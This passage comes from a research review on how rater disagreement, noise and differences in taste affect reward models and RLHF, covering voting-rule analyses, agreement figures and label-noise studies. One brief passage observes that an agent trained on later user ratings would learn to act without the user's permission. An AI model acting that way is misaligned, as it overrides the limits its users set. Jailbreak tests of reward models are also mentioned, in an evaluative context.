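A more basic remedy is to measure what happens after the rating, as a Microsoft Research team did in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 297 office workers each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them spell out their goals and break the task into parts before it wrote a draft. This group wrote better first briefs, and also better second briefs, when everyone used the plain version. There was some evidence that they remembered the material better three days later. Yet they rated the assistant as less helpful and more demanding than the other group did.

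A developer who tuned the assistant on helpfulness ratings would have removed the feature that improved the work. An AI judge scored the briefs and the team had not preregistered its analysis, which weakens the result. The low ratings are also not simply mistakes, because planning takes effort and a worker who wants an adequate brief with little trouble may reasonably prefer the plain version. Whether the ratings are biased depends on whether the true objective is the quality of the brief or the worker's whole experience of writing it.

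Disagreeable assistants are not always better, either. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with help from the same four versions of the chatbot. An AI grader that did not know which version had helped found no significant difference in the final emails, so a low user rating is not a sign of benefits that users missed.

Waiting until people have seen the results can change their ratings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that carry out tasks on websites for simulated users, which are themselves language models. On tasks that the agent had failed, these users' satisfaction averaged 3.55 out of 5 when the agent reported back, and 2.39 once they had checked the site. Real people might react differently. The later ratings also contained a new error. Some users had asked only for a draft, or to review the work first, and the agent had rightly stopped there. When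 these users checked the site and saw that nothing had changed, their satisfaction fell to 1.86. An agent trained on those ratings would learn to go ahead without permission.

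## The view that disagreement carries information

The fifth view is that many of the questions raters answer have no single right answer. Two people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive or a summary too long because they want different things. The taste term $t_{ir}$ in the measurement model is then part of what the developer set out to measure. The earlier views treat a rating that departs from the right answer as a mistake, and differ over its cause.

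Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this position perspectivism. They object to settling disagreement by majority vote because doing so treats the majority's opinion as fact and discards minority views. They add that the resulting labels may represent hardly anyone's views. In one study they cite, people judging emotions agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In another, 13 radiologists read 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them.

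The radiology result is weak evidence of real differences of opinion. If each of 13 readers made independent mistakes on 15% of the images, the majority would almost always be right, yet each reader would agree with it only about 85% of the time. The perspectivist case is stronger for questions of taste or offence, where nobody can say what a correct answer would be.

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak perspectivism from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many raters but then combine them into one, as in the Dawid-Skene method, which assumes that each item has a single true label. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels for training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to include a copy of each item for every rater's label. A developer can likewise keep every annotator's choice in comparison data, but the disagreement still disappears if the reward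 model can give each answer only one score.

### One score for a divided population

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A to answer B, each valuing it one point more, and the other 40% strongly prefer B, each valuing it five points more. For every 100 users, choosing A over B gives the first group 60 more points in total and the second group 200 fewer, so B is better by 140 points. But if users only name the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons.

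The Bradley-Terry model turns a 60–40 preference for A into a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in A's favour. With a KL penalty β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by about 58. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A 98% of the time.

More data would not help, because the record would look the same if the 60% had the strong preference and the 40% the slight one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no algorithm can always use such comparisons to rank options correctly by average benefit. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out saves these users a little time but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to go to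 college. The user's income is an example of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model.

Raters who chose less consistently would reveal more, because their random error, which other methods try to remove, would be the only evidence of how much they care. If the same users' choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, with the points as scores, the 60% would choose A only 73% of the time, while the 40% would choose B 99% of the time. A would then win 44% of all comparisons, and the pooled scores would correctly favour B.

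Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit can be lost in this way. They put each person's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that someone who gains $d$ more from one answer than from another chooses it with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$. A larger η now means more consistent choices. Distortion is the highest average benefit that any policy could provide, divided by the average that the trained policy provides. If each person makes only one comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least

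$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\eta}+1}{e^{\eta}-1}$$

This is 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.5 when η is 5, so even the best method may provide only 40% of the possible benefit when raters are consistent. When η is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse if the policy must stay close to its starting point. Real populations may lose much less than these worst cases.

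### The Borda count

With more than two candidates, a reward model follows a known voting rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the eighteenth century. In the classic version, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an equivalent definition for comparisons. The Borda count of candidate $a$ is its average chance of winning against the $m$ candidates in the set, where a comparison with itself counts as a tie:

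$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

They prove that, with enough data and a free score for each candidate, the Bradley-Terry model ranks candidates in exactly this order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in one candidate's score $r_a$ leaves the loss unchanged, which requires the candidate's average predicted win rate to equal its actual one:

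$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \mathrm{BC}(a)$$

The left side rises with $r_a$, so a candidate with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule.

Suppose the example has a third answer, and the 60% rank the answers A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A. The table leaves out each answer's tie with itself, which does not affect the order.

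| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B now gets the highest score because 40% of people put A last, although most people still prefer A to B. If the raters had never seen C, A would have won. Many developers also replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. A wins under that rule, so this routine data-cleaning step changes the result. The choice of training loss can also change the result, because different losses implement different voting rules, according to *Differential Voting* (2026).

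Raters can also exploit the Borda rule. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins.

Very small changes in the data can change how answers rank. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which two equally large groups judge three answers, and the second answer has the highest average benefit. When the third answer's share of the dataset rises from 2% to 4%, the first answer overtakes the second, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences. Language models also generate many paraphrases of the same answer, and each one counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates.

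Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, despite hidden differences, the scores rank candidates by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every candidate and are independent between candidates. The order can be distorted when some candidates divide people more than others do. The Borda count records how high each person ranks a candidate, so it tends to give strong likes and dislikes too little weight.

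It therefore favours compromises. Shirali and colleagues imagine that a third of users value a long summary at 4 points, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones an average of 1. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others and gets the highest score. Two-thirds of users then receive a summary worth a quarter as much to them as their favourite. But a long or short summary would be worth nothing to two-thirds of users, so it is debatable whether the compromise is a mistake.

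### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, answer $a$ gets a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\tau_a$, and the chance that it beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\tau_a^2 + \tau_b^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's formula with a separate noise level for each answer. $r^2$ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between the means. A low value suggests that something missing from the data is influencing people's choices.

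They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels marking it. They then tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the distributional model did so for 32% when it ranked answers by their average score, but for 13% when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of each predicted distribution. It identified the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

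Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted spread is a sensible precaution when the disagreement is about harm. But on a question of taste, it would reject an answer that 40% of people love and the rest dislike. The test also involved two sets of instructions, which differ more sharply than most people's values do. Careless rating and real differences both widen the predicted spread, so a low $r^2$ does not show which one is the cause.

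*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) introduces EDO, a method for predicting how raters will divide over whether a text is abusive, misogynistic or otherwise offensive. EDO combines several classifiers and learns how many to use and how much weight to give each. An extra term in the loss encourages or discourages disagreement among the classifiers, with the direction chosen using validation data. The table compares EDO with WEL, the strongest earlier method. F1 measures how well predictions match the majority label (higher is better), and cross-entropy measures how well the predicted probabilities match the raters' actual split (lower is better).

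| Dataset (number of raters) | F1, WEL | F1, EDO | Cross-entropy, WEL | Cross-entropy, EDO | Cross-entropy, EDO with one model per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic misogyny (3) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Abuse of chatbots (8) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Hate speech about Brexit (6) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Offensive posts (670) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

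EDO improved the predicted probabilities in every case, as measured by cross-entropy, but was slightly worse at matching the majority. On a more direct measure, the distance between the predicted split and the actual one, the pooled version of EDO did not beat the best earlier method on any dataset. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so much of the gain probably comes from making fewer of them.

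### Models for groups and individuals

A chatbot with user accounts doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It could use a separate reward model for each person, but few people will make the thousands of comparisons this requires. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a cheaper method called LoRe, in which everyone shares a small set of $K$ basic reward functions $v_k$ and person $i$ has only their own weights:

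$$r_i(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,v_k(y)$$

Once other people's comparisons have determined the basic functions, a few choices from a new user are enough to estimate that user's $K$ weights. This works only if the new user's taste is a mixture of tastes already in the data.

Modelling raters by group is a middle course between averaging over everyone and modelling each person separately. Averaging gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) criticises this as unfair to minorities and proposes a separate reward model for each kind of preference. But a person can belong to several groups, and $K$ groups give up to $2^K$ combinations of memberships, many of them nearly empty.

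In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid splitting the data this way. Their algorithm, GLHF, trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. For every group at once, it limits how often any fixed mix of answers could beat the policy in comparisons by that group's members. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of users sampled from a group, and adding more groups increases it only slightly. They tested GLHF on real people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The best fixed mix of coffees would have given the worst-off group 8% more benefit than GLHF did (a distortion of 1.08), and 28% more than a policy that ignored groups (1.28). Choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all possible answers to a question.

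Personal models are still hard to train well when each rater supplies few labels. In Cui and colleagues' study of 670 raters, classifiers that were each trained on one person's labels gave clearly worse probabilities than classifiers trained on labels drawn from all the raters. Shirali and colleagues also mention the resources needed to train and store many models.

Personalisation could also strengthen each user's own biases. In the experiments on flattery, people rated a chatbot higher when it took their side in a quarrel. A personal reward model trained on such ratings would learn to side with that user. Pooling ratings across users dilutes a bias that only a few hold, though it cannot remove one that most people share. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for all may be preferable where accuracy or safety matters more than individual taste.

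### When one policy has to serve everyone

Some decisions can't be personalised. A system that allocates donated kidneys, for example, needs a single policy, and people who disagree about it need a rule for combining their views. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* reviews the classical proofs that no such rule is perfect. Perspectivism shows that majority voting is only one possible rule, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

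Maximising average benefit can sacrifice a small group. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two policies, where the first is better than the second by Δ for most preferences and worse by Δ for the remaining small share ε. The first policy's average benefit is higher by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, so maximising the average selects it whenever ε is below one half. When ε is 10%, the average rises by 0.8Δ while the people who were already worst off lose Δ.

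The opposite approach is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi \;\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

where $r_g$ is a reward model for group $g$. A method called MaxMin-RLHF does this, with a KL penalty as usual. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out a weakness when the worst-off group is also rare in the data. The policy then depends mainly on the reward model with the fewest labels behind it. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore has the groups' reward models learn a common representation, so that a small group can benefit from the others' data.

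Shirali and colleagues raise the more basic objection that comparisons determine the differences between a group's scores but not their zero point. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves its choices unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off and therefore which policy wins. It doesn't change which policy has the highest average, because every average rises equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores give the same ranking for all scores that fit the choices. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off therefore needs a measure of how well off people are that doesn't come from comparisons alone.

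The average also requires such a measure, though this is less obvious. Bradley-Terry scores are measured in units of the rater's own inconsistency, so a rater who chooses carelessly appears to care less about the outcome.

Other rules fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) maximises total benefit subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. Nash learning from human feedback, the group-blind method in the coffee study, drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Its worst-case distortion equals the minimum that Gölz and colleagues proved, and is at most about half that of standard RLHF when raters are very consistent. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes the three answers instead of choosing one. But with only A and B and a 60–40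 split, it always chooses A unless a KL limit prevents it, so it would not help the 40% in the original example.

### Low-agreement pairs

Developers have often discarded comparisons on which raters disagree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), an early study of summarisation, tested this practice. Gooding and Mansoor trained 13-billion-parameter reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering the full range of agreement, and a random sample. The full-range set produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced by far the least accurate.

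The models also differed in what they judged well. The full-range model's scores correlated more strongly than the high-agreement model's with experts' ratings of coherence (a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.35) and relevance (0.74 against 0.51), but less strongly with their ratings of whether the summary matched the facts of the source (0.35 against 0.75). Gooding and Mansoor explain that raters agree when one summary is obviously better, and a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. On this explanation, divided votes are useful because they mark pairs of similar quality, which, unlike the perspectivists' reason, doesn't require raters to have different values.

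Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Aligning Human Sense*, a paper on video, despite its emphasis on distributions. Four people rated each video, and the researchers trust the ratings only if all four agree or if one differs by no more than a point. This excludes 29% of videos rated for how well the action fits the prompt and 43% of those rated for motion. A model trained on the trusted videos then gives the others new scores. Excluding ties, a reward model trained on the resulting scores correctly predicted 83.3% of choices about action, up from 80.3% with the raw ratings, and 87.9% of choices about motion, up from 86.4%. The test set had only 100 pairs, so these differences may be due to chance.

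The reward model predicts a distribution, but its target for each video is a single corrected score. Training minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted probability would have to move to match the target. When the target is a single score, the distance is smallest if all the predicted probability is on that score. The Wasserstein term raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, but it discourages the model from representing disagreement.

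Zhai and colleagues may have been right that many of the divided ratings were poor. Cabitza and colleagues concede that some disagreement comes from error, inattention or negligence, and they list how to separate such disagreement from real differences of opinion as an unsolved problem. Cui and colleagues say that EDO cannot tell the two apart either.

One choice per person can't show whether raters really disagree or are just guessing. If they split evenly between A and B, they may all be indifferent and guessing, or half may firmly prefer each answer. Asking everyone again would help, because people who guess repeat their first choice only half the time, while people with firm preferences nearly always do. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of rater in a population and how common each is.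 Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for having raters compare three answers instead of two.

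## What disagreement between raters consists of

Few preference projects ask anyone the same question twice. Most report only how often two different people chose the same answer. That figure combines the effects of random error, stable differences between people, and answers from raters who had no opinion or misunderstood the question. The five views make different assumptions about the size of each effect.

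### Published agreement figures

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked paid labellers to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. Pairs of labellers agreed on 72% of the comparisons they both judged. On summaries from a single model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the researchers were apparently no more consistent than the labellers, even though they wrote the instructions. The difficulty of the comparison mattered more. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest.

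*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test. The lowest of the well-known early figures, about 63%, comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but it compares the company's researchers with crowdworkers, whom the company had not selected for agreement.

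Later figures vary just as much. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, annotators agreed on 78.1% of preferences, with a kappa of 0.61. *HEART* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 for comparisons of emotional support, with 15 annotators per pair. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was low, with an alpha of 0.32.

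Some of this variation comes from the question raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they made one overall judgement. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Some of the disagreement in the overall judgements was probably about how to weigh the two.

### One figure, several explanations

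If random errors flipped 16% of ratings, two raters would agree on 73% of pairs. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but, on every pair, 16% of people firmly preferred the answer that the other 84% reject.

Adding raters does not distinguish independent errors from firm differences between raters. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labellers matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for one labeller. Independent errors would raise agreement to 78%, but so would firm differences with the same split, because both the majority and the researcher would usually be in the larger camp. The result does count against the idea that raters never err on about half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, because a majority of three would then agree with the researcher no more often than one labeller does.

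When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%. This suggests many disagreements arose because someone had overlooked something, although people also give way in discussions.

### Asking the same people again

Raters who judge the same pairs again after forgetting their first answers will repeat those answers 73% of the time if all the disagreement between raters is random error, and every time if it is all firm preference.

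Let $a$ be the rate at which two people agree, and $r$ the rate at which one person repeats a choice. Count a choice of the first answer as +1 and of the second as −1. On balanced pairs, the choices have a variance of 1. The correlation between two people's choices is $2a-1$, and the correlation between one person's two choices is $2r-1$. The variance therefore divides into

$$\underbrace{2a-1}_{\text{shared judgement}} \;+\; \underbrace{2(r-a)}_{\text{stable differences}} \;+\; \underbrace{2(1-r)}_{\text{random error}} \;=\; 1$$

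If two people agree 73% of the time and each repeats 85% of their own choices, the shares are 46%, 24% and 30%.

Invalid answers can end up in any of the three parts. Guesses by raters with no opinion add to random error. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "polite" adds to the stable differences, and a misunderstanding that all raters have counts as shared judgement. Random error also includes choices that are not mistakes, because a rater who finds both answers acceptable may pick a different one each time. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of answers a rater finds acceptable from the one they report when forced to choose.

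Scores need an extra term because raters also differ in severity. The covariance between two raters' scores for the same candidate is the variance due to the candidate, and the covariance between one rater's scores for different candidates is the variance due to severity. One rater's repeated scores for the same candidate also share that rater's particular taste for it, so subtracting those two variances from their covariance leaves the variance due to taste. A term for the occasion absorbs any shift common to all raters, such as harsher scoring on the second day, and the remaining variance is random error.

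Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a similar model for labels, with separate terms for the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, momentary lapses, and how well the rater and the item suit each other. They found evidence of all four in a dataset of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes how four annotators explained each of these labels and later checked them. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 once the annotators withdrew those they no longer stood by, so disagreement relative to chance fell by about a quarter. Alpha rose to 0.69 after the annotators also checked one another's labels, but annotators may reject a colleague's unusual reading as readily as a wrong one.

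*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of chatbot preferences. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but a gap of this size could be due to chance in such a small sample. If every change was a reversal caused by independent errors, 68% agreement implies a flip rate of 20% per judgment, but some changes may have been from a preference to a tie.

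These participants repeated their own choices less often than OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another, so random error could be a large part of disagreement about chatbot answers. But each participant judged answers to their own queries, so no two saw the same pair, and the retest can be used to estimate $r$ but not $a$.

### Scores and comparisons of the same texts

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) comes closer to giving both numbers. Two graduate students from a group of 33 judged each of 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue data. Each student scored the two answers separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between them directly. The difference between the scores also gives a choice, so the two formats can be compared.

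| | Two students, separate scores | Two students, direct choice | One student, across both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Direct comparison hardly improved agreement. The students also agreed with themselves across formats only slightly more often than they agreed with each other. If we treat weighted kappa as a rough correlation, shared judgement accounts for about 40% of the variance in choices, differences between students that persisted across formats for at least 10%, and random error for at most 50%. These are rough estimates from one class, which was deliberately given no definition of "quality".

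Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused large disagreements in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few texts are ambiguous in every format. But each pair had only two raters, so much of the difference between formats could be due to chance.

In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. They used the five-point scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they gave a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from having more data, because a ranking built from comparisons uses several judgements of each painting, whereas a score is a single judgement. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that comparisons are more reliable.

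### How large stable differences are

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In one of them, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. After Higashi removed each face's average and each rater's average, 47% of the variance remained. This remainder contains both taste and random error, which can't be separated because nobody rated a face twice.

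To find the predictable part, Higashi trained a model to estimate people's tastes from some of their ratings and predict the rest. For faces, 20 ratings per person raised the correlation with that person's other ratings from 0.59, using the population average, to 0.62, a gain of about four percentage points of explained variance. For artworks, 100 ratings per person raised it from 0.43 to 0.58, or about 14 points. But when 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, the gain was only about three points, so the size of the stable differences depends on the raters as well as on what they judge. These figures are lower limits, since the model misses any taste that its features don't capture.

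Demographic groups are a poor substitute for information about individual raters. The model's estimates of people's tastes contained little information about their age or sex. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly concludes that variation in text labels may come more from how individuals react to particular items than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

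Some raters may have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same survey questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that preference data contain many such answers, known as non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw part of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as confusion about the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion. Since they looked only at large inconsistencies, these proportions don't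 show how common non-attitudes are overall. PRISM's users score several models' replies side by side, so the score for a reply to a greeting may depend on the other replies shown with it.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. It contains three pairs of prompts that, in the researchers' view, make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, the differences nearly cancelled out, so the average moved by only one point. For two requests to override a reactor's safety controls, the average fell from 80 to 65. More raters would average out the first kind of inconsistency but not the second. The second may not be an error, because one reactor prompt may have seemed less dangerous.

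The study's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of prompts the rater scored}}$$

They split the raters at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew panels of five, and used a threshold of 50 to decide whether the majority considered a prompt harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Removing the less consistent raters therefore changed about 11% of verdicts. The 18.6% figure apparently adds the two results together.

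The filter also doesn't measure whether raters repeat their answers. Suppose one rater gives mild prompts about self-harm a 10 and severe ones a 90, while another gives them all a 95. The first rater will usually have the higher inconsistency ratio, even if that rater would give exactly the same scores a week later. About half of the variance in the ratio came from differences between themes and only about a tenth from differences between raters, as we would expect if the ratio mainly reflects how varied each theme's prompts are.

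Raters with low ratios also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Keeping only these raters makes the panel stricter, which would change some verdicts even if the excluded raters were just as careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labellers with poor agreement did not improve theirs.

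### The best correlation a model could reach

Developers often train and test models on the average of several ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the highest correlation that any model could reach with such averages. A perfect predictor would give each item the average score of an unlimited panel of similar raters. The observed averages vary more than these perfect scores, because each comes from only a few ratings. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with variance $s_i^2$, its average has a sampling variance of $s_i^2/m_i$. Subtracting the mean sampling variance over $n$ items from $V_Y$, the variance of the observed averages, gives

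$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{V_Y - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{V_Y}}$$

If the averages have a variance of 1 and sampling accounts for 0.2 of it, the best possible correlation is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89. The formula allows both the number of ratings and the level of disagreement to differ between items. When every item has the same number of ratings, a common alternative is the square root of the average's reliability, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses.

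The square of Rho-Perfect estimates the correlation between two independent panels. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that two panels had rated, and so tested the estimate by splitting existing panels in half. The estimate was within 0.01 of the actual correlation on three of four datasets. On the fourth, a speech dataset, the estimate was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30.

Cumlin then applied the method to a model that predicts the sound quality of speech recordings. The test set has 2,500 clips with five ratings each.

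| Clips | Model's correlation with ratings | Highest possible (Rho-Perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Bandpass-filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 |

On clips with bursts of distortion, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only 0.70 with the average ratings, because those averages are noisy. Dividing the model's 0.39 by this limit gives 0.56, an estimate of its correlation with noise-free averages. The same calculation gives 0.92 for all clips. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of the drop, but the model also performs worse on these clips.

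Rho-Perfect treats differences in taste as noise and shared bias as signal, so a high value does not mean that individual raters agree. A large panel can give very stable averages even when its members are deeply divided. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, found that random halves of the human data gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. It warns that this figure is not a ceiling on human performance.

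### A study that would settle the shares

In both the retest of ten people and the student data, random error could be the largest part of disagreement about chatbot answers, which would favour the view that noise averages out. The perspectivists' case is strongest for art, but the student data suggest that raters have some stable differences over chatbot answers too. Raters also differ enough in how they use scales to justify modelling them, but the filtering results don't show that removing the less consistent raters improves the data. Neither random error nor stable differences would add much support to the view that optimisation exploits errors, because selection favours any part of a score that isn't quality. None of these methods tests for shared bias, since they all count it as agreement.

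To measure the shares, a few dozen raters could judge the same several hundred pairs of chatbot answers twice, at least a week apart. They would need a tie option, and the order of the answers should be random. About 1,000 repeated choices would estimate $r$ to within roughly 2.5 percentage points and the share of random error to within five. The actual precision would be somewhat lower because each rater supplies many of the choices. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that 500 repeats would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings.

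Rewording the question for some repeats would show which answers depend on the wording. Interviews could identify raters who consistently misunderstand the question. The study would also need some pairs with independently known answers, to detect bias that the raters share.

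## How much wrong labelling training tolerates

If random error is the largest part of disagreement about chatbot answers, roughly one in five or six recorded choices may be wrong. A developer then has to decide whether to train on the labels as they are or correct for the errors. Researchers usually test the effect of wrong labels by flipping a known share of the labels in a dataset, training a system on the result, and comparing it with one trained on the original labels.

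### Early tests on robots and small language models

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated people who compare clips of a robot. The ideal version always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Other versions picked the wrong clip 10% of the time, followed the Bradley-Terry model, called close pairs a tie, or skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. Ties and skipped pairs did no harm, and they helped on the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Wrong labels often led to poor performance, and label smoothing hardly improved it. The walking robots learned from at most 2,000 comparisons, so each error may have had a large effect.

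*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with those of an ideal simulated labeller for teaching a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and their most common verdict became the human label. The simulated labels came from the same scoring function that measured final performance. In the first round, the human and simulated labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, yet policies trained on that round's human labels scored higher on all three tasks. After the tenth and final round, the policies trained on simulated labels scored higher. For standing, the policy trained on simulated labels reached 96% of the score achieved by training directly on the scoring function, compared with 61% for the policy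 trained on human labels.

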